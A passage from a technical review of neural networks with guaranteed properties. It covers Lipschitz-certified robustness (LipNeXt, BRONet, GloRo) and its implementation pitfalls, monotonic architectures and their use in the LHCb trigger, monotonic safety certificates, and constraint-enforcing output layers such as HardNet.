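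With the earlier scores of 3.0 and 1.6, both slopes bounded by 1, and ε = 0.8, the score of ⊥ is 1.6 + 2 · 0.8 = 3.2. The network therefore abstains, even though the label is stable up to 0.99. The formula assumes that both scores can change at their full rate at once. A refined version bounds the slope of their difference instead, here by √2. This lowers the score of ⊥ to about 2.73, so the network returns a label.

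Leino and colleagues train the network with an ordinary classification loss, treating ⊥ as an extra label that is never correct. Gradient descent can lower this loss by raising the score of the true label, lowering the scores of other labels or reducing the slope bounds. These bounds are products of spectral norms, so they depend smoothly on the weights. The layers' Lipschitz constants don't have to stay at 1, but training discourages any steepness that doesn't help the margin. On MNIST, the network correctly classified and certified 63% of the test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58.

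### When the code breaks the guarantee

These guarantees hold only if the code computes the constants correctly. Many programs estimate the spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much the vector stretches. For diag(2, 0.1) and a starting vector with equal coordinates, the first estimate is 1.42 and the second is about 1.998. The estimates approach the true value of 2 from below, so a program that stops early uses a constant that is too small and reports radii that are too large.

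This and other flaws have had serious effects. The study that led to the machine-checked certifier mentioned earlier had examined GloRo's reference code. Brau and colleagues report that in one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (*Orthogonium*, 2026) found critical errors in existing implementations of orthogonal layers while testing their own library.

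Rounding can make a certificate false even when the certifier's code is correct. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier that computes exactly, because the network it certifies rounds its results. Someone who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense, because its output changes in tiny jumps. Murray therefore uses the constant of the exact network and adds a separate bound on the rounding error throughout the ball.

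### LipNeXt and its rivals

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, is the largest of these networks so far. The table compares it with BRONet, its closest competitor, and AOL, an older design with nearly orthogonal layers. BRONet comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). The last three columns give certified robust accuracy at three Euclidean radii. "Extra" means that the training data included images from a generative model.

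| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, extra | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, extra | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
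| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a change of 36/255 spread evenly over them alters each by about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255.

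LipNeXt has the best results in most columns, but older designs do better at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 without extra images. Hu and colleagues mention AOL as the only exception, but their table shows that SLL is also ahead, with 47.1%. Without extra images, making LipNeXt even larger raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy, a case of the robust overfitting described earlier.

ImageNet, with photographs from 1,000 classes, has long been the weak point of these networks:

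| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when BRONet has no extra images, but by only 0.5 points when it does. Extra images raised the certified accuracy of an 86-million-parameter BRONet almost as much as 2 billion parameters raised LipNeXt's. At a radius of 1, for which Hu and colleagues trained separate networks, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. The earlier network in that comparison reached 14.2% certified accuracy, but it had only 51 million parameters.

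For Euclidean distance, the main alternative to Lipschitz networks is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the label with the most votes. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes these as the two strongest approaches. They are closely related because, as Brau and colleagues explain, a suitable rescaling of the vote shares has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any underlying network, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the certified radius is about 0.64.

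*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a method that uses smoothing noise and certifies 32.7% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 1.5, well above LipNeXt's 22.4% at the smaller radius of 1. Standard smoothing has to estimate the vote shares from samples, so each prediction needs many runs of the network and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. LipNeXt needs only one run per prediction, and its certificate is deterministic.

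### What the limit costs in accuracy

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks of similar design on CIFAR-10 with different limits L. The attack column gives accuracy under a standard set of attacks at a radius of 0.5, and the last column gives certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14).

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
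| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| No limit, ordinary training | 93.0% | 0.3% | none |
| No limit, trained with PGD | 87.0% | 61.9% | none |

The network with the highest certified accuracy has almost 15 points less clean accuracy than the network trained ordinarily. Only the L = 128 network, among the Lipschitz networks in the table, is more accurate than the PGD-trained network, and none is harder to attack. However, 61.9% is only an upper estimate of the PGD-trained network's robustness.

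The tightest limit L does not give the most robust network. Dividing all scores by a constant changes L without changing any certified radius, so L matters only through its effect on training. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as the scores move apart. With L = 1, the scores cannot move far apart, so training keeps pushing for wider margins on images that are already classified correctly, at the expense of difficult ones. With L = 128, a tiny distance between images is enough for a low loss, so training does little to widen the margins.

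Chiron and colleagues adjusted L during training, lowering it when the network was overconfident and raising it when the network was underconfident. L settled near 35, and clean accuracy was 86.6%. The network's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but it certified only 34.5% of the images, far fewer than the network with L = 4. A separate loss setting that favors wider margins raised the certified share to 63.1% but lowered clean accuracy to 76.9%.

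More training data also improves certified robust accuracy, by about 5% per doubling of the training set in a CIFAR-10 measurement that Brau and colleagues cite. A larger network is not necessarily slower to train. An epoch on ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

A network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 cannot represent a function with a slope steeper than 1. This limits the network when its output is a quantity, such as a price or a steering angle. Béthune and colleagues argue that, contrary to a common objection, it does not limit classifiers, because classification depends only on which score is highest. Any network g has some Lipschitz constant L, and the network g/L has a constant of 1 and gives each input the same label as g, so its decision boundary and accuracy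 are the same. To illustrate how flexible 1-Lipschitz classifiers are, they trained one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

Rescaling a function to make it 1-Lipschitz can preserve its labels but leave the certified radius much smaller than the distance to the boundary. The function f from the first section is an example. It is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises with slope 5, and is 1 from x = 0.6. If the label is A where f(x) is below 0.5 and B where it is above, the boundary is at x = 0.5. The score (f(x) − 0.5)/5 is 1-Lipschitz and gives the same labels. When the sign of a single score decides the label, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by the Lipschitz constant L. At x = 0 this radius is only 0.1, although the boundary is 0.5 away. The score x − 0.5 is also 1-Lipschitz and has the same boundary, but its certified radius at x = 0 is the full 0.5.

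In general, the best 1-Lipschitz score for a given boundary is the distance to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Béthune and colleagues prove that no other 1-Lipschitz score gives larger certificates without making more errors. Nobody can write down this distance function for real images, because it requires knowing the ideal boundary.

So the limit doesn't rule out any decision boundary, but training still has to find a good one with wide margins around the data. Béthune and colleagues blame much of the poor accuracy in earlier work on badly chosen loss settings. With better settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the experiments with different values of L suggest that few of its correct answers would have had a useful radius.

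### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that small networks cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training samples with d input variables each, and its training error is clearly below the level of noise in the labels. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order

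√(nd/p)

A network needs about n parameters to fit n samples of dimension d, but about nd to fit them with a slope that doesn't grow with n or d. For MNIST, nd is 60,000 · 784, or about 47 million. A network with a hundredth as many parameters would need a slope about ten times as large.

The proof rests on a property of many high-dimensional distributions called isoperimetry: a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If the labels are random, equal to 1 or −1, a fixed function has to be far from its typical value on many of the n samples to fit them. The probability of this is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the probability that at least one of them fits is at most about

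e^p · e^(−nd/L²)

This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

The law assumes that the weights are not extremely large, and Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks that violate it by using huge weights. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that for two-layer networks with ReLU or similar activations, the law holds for weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) extended the law to inputs with more frequent extreme values, provided that the network is not too complex for the number of samples. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers.

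Bubeck and Sellke also estimated, in a passage they call highly speculative, that a robust network for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest LipNeXt has 2 billion, and its results were still improving with size. But the law gives only a minimum size, and Peter cites models that remain non-robust at any size. The law also applies only to networks that fit their training labels below the noise level. Training can stop before that point, as Bubeck and Sellke note, and then a smaller network may be smooth.

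The law concerns a function's maximum slope over the whole input space. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data even when its average slope is extremely small. A small network that must be steep somewhere may therefore still be flat around most of the inputs it receives.

### Local bounds at each input

Certifying one input requires only a bound on the slope within the ball around that input. This local Lipschitz constant is never larger than the global one. In the one-dimensional example, f is flat from 0 to 0.4, so a local bound certifies a radius of 0.4 at x = 0, while the global constant certifies a radius of 0.1.

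Local bounds can also be easier to tighten. If a network has a ReLU between the layers diag(2, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 3), and the first ReLU unit is off throughout some ball, then only the second coordinate affects the output there. The product bound on that ball falls from 2 · 3 = 6 to 0.1 · 3 = 0.3.

The drawback is that a local bound has to be computed again for every new input, including each image in a training batch. Leino and colleagues compute their global bound once and reuse it for every input. They also argue that the gap between the two kinds of bound can shrink during training, because GloRo training penalizes steepness anywhere. Their proof that a global constant can certify as many points as local ones uses a function with the same slope everywhere. The function assigns each part of the input space to the nearest data point, and its score is the distance to the closest border between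 parts with different labels.

For cube-shaped regions on colour images, methods that compute bounds separately for each ball achieve higher accuracy than networks built to have a bounded Lipschitz constant. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses certified training and reports 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every colour value may change by up to 2/255. SortNet, a network that is 1-Lipschitz for this kind of distance, reaches 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy. On MNIST, where each pixel may change by up to 0.3, the two have nearly the same certified accuracy, at 93.98% and 93.40% respectively.

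LipNeXt's Euclidean certificates don't close this gap. A Euclidean certificate needs a radius of at least 111/255 to cover the CIFAR-10 cube, because the cube's corners are that far from its centre. At the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, the best LipNeXt model certifies 55.8% of the images.

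## Networks built to be monotonic

A penalty on negative slopes corrects a network only near the points where training applies it, and a verifier has to recheck monotonicity whenever the weights change. Engineers can avoid both steps by choosing an architecture that is monotonic for all values of its weights.

### Non-negative weights

The simplest monotonic network has non-negative weights, biases of any sign, and activation functions that never decrease. If an input rises, every weighted sum in the first layer rises or stays the same, because no weight is negative. The activations then also rise or stay the same, so the same argument applies to each later layer. This argument doesn't depend on data or on limits on the inputs, so it holds over the whole input domain.

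Gradient descent can adjust an unrestricted matrix θ, while the layer uses the absolute values or squares of θ's entries as weights, so no weight is negative. If the output should fall as an input rises, the engineer flips the sign of that input.

A network that is monotonically increasing in all its inputs is also easy to check on a hyper-rectangle. Its output is lowest when every input is at its lower limit and highest when every input is at its upper limit. Two runs of the network therefore give the exact output range, without the loose bounds and repeated splitting that other networks require.

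### Why ReLU is not enough

ReLU is a convex function, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on its graph never falls below the graph between them. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, because such weights preserve convexity from layer to layer.

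The function min(x, 1), which rises to 1 and then stays flat, is not convex. Suppose a convex function h is within e of it at x = 0, 1 and 2, where the correct values are 0, 1 and 1. Then

1 − e ≤ h(1) ≤ (h(0) + h(2))/2 ≤ (e + 1 + e)/2 = 1/2 + e

so e is at least 1/4, however many units and layers the network has. The function f from the first section has the same problem, because it becomes flat at 0.6. Its formula, 5·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.6), needs a negative weight.

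The traditional remedy is a bounded activation such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It isn't convex, but it caps the network's output, so the network cannot continue a rising trend beyond the data. It also slows training, because non-negative weights add up positive numbers and push the sigmoids onto the flat part of their curve. Sartor and colleagues measured the average gradient in untrained networks with 128 units per layer. With sigmoids, it was 0.0019 for four layers and 0.00099 for ten. With ReLU and non-negative weights, it instead grew with depth, from 3.54 to 3,311.

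### Constraining only some inputs

Most applications need monotonicity in only a few inputs. In the COMPAS data, it applies to 4 of 13 inputs, and in a dataset for predicting comments on blog posts, to 8 of 280.

The first layer's weights can then have any sign for the free inputs. From the second layer on, all weights must still be non-negative, because every unit may depend on a constrained input. With ReLU, this makes the output convex in the free inputs too, although they were meant to be unrestricted.

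A separate, unrestricted network can solve this by processing the free inputs first and passing its results to the monotonic part. If the free inputs stay fixed, these results do too, so raising a constrained input still never lowers the output.

### Minima, maxima and integrals

In 1997, Joseph Sill proposed a network that combines linear functions with non-negative weights:

f(x) = max over groups k of [ min over j in group k of (wₖⱼ·x + bₖⱼ) ]

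Minima and maxima of non-decreasing functions are non-decreasing, and minima need not be convex. For example, a single group with the functions x and 1 gives exactly min(x, 1). *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reports that these min-max networks can approximate any monotonic function, that Daniels and Velikova extended the approach to partial monotonicity in 2010, and that Igel introduced a smooth version in 2024 that is easier to train. The original is hard to train because a single linear function determines the output at each input, so a gradient step for that input changes only that function.

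Wehenkel and Louppe (2019) train a network whose output is always positive and integrate that output. The integral always increases because its slope is the network's output. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) brings monotonicity to networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight.

### Activations that flatten on alternate sides

ReLU can still work if some layers use its mirror image,

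ReLU′(z) = −ReLU(−z) = min(z, 0)

which leaves negative numbers unchanged and turns positive ones into 0. Both functions never decrease, but ReLU is flat on the left and ReLU′ on the right. With non-negative weights throughout,

min(x, 1) = ReLU′(x − 1) + 1

f(x) = ReLU′(5·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 1) + 1

Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers (four layers including the output) can fit any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points, provided its activations never decrease and saturate on alternate sides from one hidden layer to the next. An activation saturates on one side if it approaches a finite limit there. Earlier proofs required step functions as activations. The first also required more hidden layers than inputs, which a 2022 result reduced to four layers in total.

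The proof constructs the network. Number the points x₁ to xₙ so that their target values never fall, and use activations that saturate on the left, right and left:

1. Take any two points xᵢ and xⱼ with i < j. At least one coordinate of xⱼ is larger than that of xᵢ, since otherwise monotonicity would be violated. A first-layer unit with a very large weight on that coordinate is 0 at xᵢ and positive at xⱼ.
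2. For each i, a second-layer unit combines these results. It is negative at xᵢ and 0 at every later point.
3. For each i, a third-layer unit combines the second-layer units of all earlier points. It is positive at xᵢ and every later point, and 0 at every earlier one.
4. The output adds up the third-layer units, scaled so that unit i contributes the increase from the target at xᵢ₋₁ to the target at xᵢ. These increases are never negative, and at xᵢ they add up to the correct value.

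The printed proof allows points with equal targets to be in any order, but step 1 can fail for some orders. Step 1 holds if, among these points, any point that is below another in every coordinate comes before it.

Fitting a monotonic network to a grid of points also constrains its output between them. Within a grid cell with lower corner a and upper corner b, the output must lie between the network's values at a and b. For a continuous target, fitting a fine enough grid therefore gives any desired accuracy throughout a box, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

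### Non-positive weights

The same theorem covers networks that use only ordinary ReLU, provided that all their weights are non-positive. Two such layers in a row reverse the order twice, so an even number of them gives a non-decreasing function. For example,

min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

uses the weight −1 twice. In general, reversing the signs of the weights before and after a ReLU has the same effect as replacing it with ReLU′. Four layers of non-positive weights are therefore equivalent to four layers of non-negative weights with alternating activations, and can approximate any monotonic function. Whether activations that never saturate would also work, such as leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope on the left, is a question that Sartor and colleagues leave open.

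These networks can be hard to start training. If all the inputs are positive and the added constants are 0, every first-layer unit outputs 0 and has no gradient. Sartor and colleagues therefore leave the weights unrestricted and let their signs choose the activation:

layer(x) = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. When x rises, σ(−x) falls, so its product with a negative weight rises. In the test of untrained networks, the average gradient was 0.010 with four layers and 1.259 with ten.

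They compared this design with other monotonic models on five datasets. The last two columns give prediction errors, so lower is better.

| Network | COMPAS | Loan defaults | Heart disease | Car fuel consumption | Blog comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 10.31 | 0.154 |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 10.14 | 0.163 |
| Lipschitz network plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 7.58 | 0.160 |
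| Sign-dependent activation | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 7.34 | 0.149 |

The new design had the best or joint best result on every dataset, but the old sigmoid network came within 0.2 percentage points of it on COMPAS and loan defaults. The clearest gain was on heart disease. On fuel consumption, its lead over the Lipschitz network was smaller than the variation between runs, which was 1.20 for the latter.

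### Adding a straight line to a Lipschitz network

The third network in the table has no restriction on the signs of its weights. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, start with a Lipschitz network g that satisfies

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ λ · (|x₁ − x′₁| + … + |xₙ − x′ₙ|)

for all inputs x and x′. They then add a linear term for the set I of inputs in which the output should be monotonic:

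f(x) = g(x) + λ · Σ xᵢ, with the sum over i in I

If a chosen input rises by t while the others stay fixed, g falls by at most λt and the linear term rises by λt, so the output f never falls. The slope of f lies between 0 and 2λ in each chosen input and between −λ and λ in each of the others.

Measuring distance as the sum of the absolute coordinate changes lets g have the steepest allowed slope in every input at once. A Euclidean bound of λ would also make f monotonic, but f could never be flat in two of the chosen inputs at the same point, because g would need a slope of −λ in both. Its Euclidean slope would then be at least λ√2, which exceeds the bound.

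This distance also makes the bound easy to enforce. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column of its matrix, so a program can compute it directly, whereas it would have to estimate the spectral norm. In a network with m layers, Kitouni and colleagues scale down every column whose sum exceeds λ^(1/m). They use sorting activations, which let g have a slope of exactly −λ wherever f should be flat.

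They also warn about correlated inputs. Suppose x₂ = −x₁ throughout the training data, and the output should be monotonic in both. No two data points then differ in only one of these inputs, so the guarantee covers comparisons that never occur in the data. Across the data points, the output may still rise or fall as x₁ rises.

### Gaps in the data

Kitouni and colleagues tested the construction on noisy samples of the function log(x), with noise that grows as x increases. They left out part of the range, either beyond the last data point or between two groups of points. They trained each type of network on four noisy datasets, from 10 random starting points per dataset, with λ = 1.

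The unconstrained networks fit the noise and were not monotonic. Their direction beyond the data depended largely on the noise in the last one or two points, and they were even less predictable in the gap between the two groups. The constrained networks were monotonic in every case, even where the last few points appeared to trend downward.

The guarantees differ between the two cases. In a gap between a and b, a monotonic function of one input has to stay between f(a) and f(b). Beyond the last point b, monotonicity provides only a lower limit, and the slope bound adds an upper one:

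f(b) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b) + 2λ(x − b)

When a network has several inputs, a data point is less likely to limit the output at another point. It does so only if its constrained inputs are all lower or all higher than the other point's, and its free inputs are the same. With ten independent constrained inputs and no free ones, a given data point has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being lower than a new point in every input.

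### Selecting collisions at LHCb

The construction was designed for LHCb, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) that studies particles containing heavy quarks. These particles typically travel about a centimetre before they decay. Each second, the detector produces about 4 terabytes of data but can store only 10 gigabytes, so software called the trigger decides which collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest.

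Kitouni and colleagues' network for the first stage of the trigger uses four measurements of a possible decay, including two particles' total momentum at right angles to the beam and a measure of how far their tracks pass from the collision point. High values of both usually indicate a heavy particle, but in the training data the highest values come more often from background, such as particles that hit the detector material. An unconstrained network therefore learned to reject the most displaced decays. Such a network would discard unusually long-lived particles, including some that physicists have proposed to explain dark matter.

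If a network is monotonic in momentum and displacement, a larger displacement can never lower the score when the other measurements stay the same. In a simplified version with two inputs, this constraint reduced the number of heavy particles selected by a few percent overall, but the network selected long-lived ones almost as often as others. The full network has three layers of width 20 and runs four times as fast as the decision trees it replaced.

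The second stage uses larger networks. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes one for pairs of tracks, monotonic in 4 of its 9 inputs, and one for groups of three tracks, monotonic in 7 of its 17. On a type of decay absent from the training data, the network for pairs kept more of the highly displaced candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size. Its efficiency, the share of heavy particles it keeps, still dropped at the largest displacements, because the inputs without the monotonicity constraint can look more like background there.

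Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues found in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes in the LHCb topological b trigger* (2026) that having more collisions per beam crossing makes this problem worse. The average number of visible collisions per crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3, so the software more often combines tracks from different collisions into what looks like a long-lived particle. The networks never receive the lifetime itself, so monotonicity in their inputs cannot guarantee that the score rises with lifetime.

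Albrecht and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training on the relation between score and lifetime. Without it, efficiency for groups of three tracks in one simulated decay fell by 2.2 percentage points per picosecond of lifetime beyond 4 picoseconds. The better of two penalties reduced this drop to 0.7 points per picosecond. This improvement comes from training on simulated collisions and, unlike the monotonicity in momentum, is not guaranteed.

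LHCb used these networks during Run 3, the LHC's most recent period of data taking. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the second-stage networks outperformed the decision trees from Run 2. Lipschitz networks also identified electrons and muons in the first stage, according to *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (2026). The trigger is not currently selecting collisions, because CERN has switched the LHC off for an upgrade, as it announced on June 29, 2026. CERN plans to restart the collider in 2030.

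### Safety certificates for thousands of variables

A monotonic network can also serve as a proof about another system. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, train networks as barrier certificates, which prove that a system never enters an unsafe state. With x⁺ for the state one step after x, a certificate B needs three constants γ ≤ δ < η such that

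- B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state,
- B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state, and
- B(x) ≤ δ ⟹ B(x⁺) ≤ δ for every state.

The system starts with B at or below δ and can never rise above it, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

The method applies to monotone systems, in which raising the current state never lowers a later one. In Alavi and colleagues' traffic model, for example, more cars on one stretch of road never lead to fewer cars later. The unsafe set must also be closed upwards, meaning that raising any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Under these conditions, they prove that the system is safe exactly when a monotonic certificate exists.

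Monotonicity reduces the third condition to a check at two corners of each box of states. For a box with lower corner l and upper corner u, it is enough that

B(l) ≤ δ ⟹ B(u⁺) ≤ δ

If some state x in the box has B(x) ≤ δ, then B(l) ≤ δ as well. The check gives B(u⁺) ≤ δ, and x⁺ cannot be higher than u⁺, so B(x⁺) ≤ δ. Each box has two corners to check, whatever the number of variables.

Their architecture, the Max-Monotone Network, takes the minimum of several branches:

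N(x) = min over j of Nⱼ(gⱼ(x))

Each Nⱼ is a small network with one input and non-negative weights. The first feature, g₀, is the largest coordinate of x, and every other gⱼ is the largest of several linear functions with non-negative weights. Alavi and colleagues prove that such networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function with bounded slopes on the box [0, 1]ⁿ.

They used only a simulator of each system, without its equations:

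| System | Variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of interacting species | 2,000 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

Two earlier methods that don't exploit monotonicity ran out of memory or failed to finish within 12 hours on all of these systems. They failed on the population model with as few as three species. A classical min-max network and a network with non-negative weights also failed to certify the population and traffic systems within 12 hours.

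The test problems suit the new architecture particularly well. In each, a state is unsafe if at least one variable exceeds a common limit, that is, if the largest coordinate exceeds it. The feature g₀ supplies the largest coordinate, while the other architectures have to learn to compute it.

The number of boxes can also grow quickly. On a road with only two segments, the one-step condition above failed with four boxes and needed 103,000, while a version that follows the system for 100 steps succeeded with four. The claim that the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables depends on the number of boxes staying fixed. The proof is also valid only if the system is monotone, which Alavi and colleagues assume from knowledge of the system.

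### When the true relation falls

If the true relation falls by D between two inputs, a function that cannot fall must be wrong by at least D/2 at one of them. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, uses a fictitious medical study in which the average health outcome at dose t is

m(t) = 10 · sin(πt/14), for t between 0 and 10

The outcome rises to 10 at a dose of 7, then falls to 7.8 at a dose of 10. A network that is monotonically increasing in the dose therefore has an error of at least 1.1 at one of these two doses. It also predicts that the highest dose is at least as good as any other, and more data cannot correct this.

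At LHCb, physicists impose monotonicity even though the training data doesn't follow it at extreme values. They accept more background in order to keep the most displaced decays, which are worth studying. In medicine, requiring a model's output to be monotonic in dose could hide the harm of an overdose.

### Steep jumps

Monotonicity restricts the direction of change but not its size. The network in the proof by Sartor and colleagues computes a staircase function, and larger weights can make its steps as steep as desired. Two inputs that differ by less than a sensor's error can then receive very different outputs, even though the network is still monotonic.

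Kitouni and colleagues found that decision trees that were monotonic in momentum and displacement also kept the long-lived particles, but the boundary between accepted and rejected decays was jagged. The share of particles selected could therefore change sharply with momentum, which makes it harder to correct a measured momentum spectrum for the particles the trigger missed.

Their network avoids such jumps because g has a bounded slope. LHCb's first-stage network uses λ = 2, so raising a monotonic input by 0.01, on the scale the network uses, can raise the score by at most 0.04.

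## Output layers that enforce a constraint on every input

Lipschitz and monotonic networks each guarantee one property. Many requirements instead restrict which outputs are allowed at each input. For example, a steering command must stay within what the motor can deliver and keep the vehicle clear of obstacles. A final layer added to an ordinary network can enforce such a rule. The network computes an output u, and the layer maps u into the set of outputs allowed for the input x. Every output passes through this layer, so the rule holds on the whole input domain, whatever the weights.

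Sigmoid and softmax layers keep a network's output within a simple fixed set for every input. Newer layers handle sets that change with the input. They correct outputs that fall outside the set, and the correction has a gradient almost everywhere, so training can take it into account.

An output layer can easily handle conditions that link several input variables, because it only has to evaluate the condition at the current input. The region close to the line y = −x is not a box, so training had to search a larger region.

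### One linear constraint

Suppose the allowed outputs satisfy a·y ≤ b, where a and b may depend on x. If the proposal u already satisfies this, the layer returns it unchanged. Otherwise the layer subtracts a multiple t of a, chosen so that the result lies exactly on the limit:

a·(u − ta) = a·u − t‖a‖² = b, so t = (a·u − b) / ‖a‖²

A ReLU combines the two cases:

y = u − a · ReLU(a·u − b) / ‖a‖²

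No allowed output is closer to u than the layer's output. For any allowed z, a·(u − z) is at least a·u − b and at most ‖a‖ times the distance between u and z. That distance is therefore at least (a·u − b)/‖a‖, which is how far the layer moves u.

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example with two outputs in which the first must be at least x times the second, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. At x = 1, the proposal (3, 5) gives a·u = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so t = 1 and the layer returns (4, 4). At x = 2, the same proposal gives t = 7/5 and the layer returns (4.4, 2.2).

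### Several constraints at once

HardNet enforces several two-sided constraints l ≤ Ay ≤ h, where each row of the matrix A describes one constraint and A, l and h may all depend on x. Its correction is

y = u + A⁺ · [ReLU(l − Au) − ReLU(Au − h)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying this equation by A gives the effect on each constrained value. A value outside its limits moves to the nearest limit, and all others stay the same. Enforcing one constraint therefore cannot break another. The inverse exists only if no row of A is a linear combination of the others, which limits HardNet to at most as many two-sided constraints as there are outputs.

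The layer does not reduce what the network can approximate, as long as the target function g obeys the constraints. Suppose the proposal u is within e of g(x). Each row of Au can exceed its limit by no more than it differs from the same row of Ag(x), so the correction has a length of at most ‖A⁺‖·‖A‖·e. The final error is therefore at most

(1 + ‖A⁺‖·‖A‖) · e

If A varies continuously over a closed, bounded domain, this factor has a finite maximum. The corrected output can then reach any desired accuracy if an ordinary network approximates g closely enough.

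Min and Azizan tested the layer on a function of one variable whose graph had to avoid certain regions. The inputs ranged from −2 to 2, but all 50 training points lay between −1.2 and 1.2.

| Method | Mean squared error | Largest violation | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.14 ms |
| Penalty at the training points | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.15 ms |
| DC3, which corrects outputs in repeated gradient steps | 1.15 | 2.31 | 6.02 ms |
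| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.88 ms |

Outside the training data, both the error and the largest violation were higher with the penalty than without it. HardNet's error was low partly because its constraints provide information about the output where there is no data.

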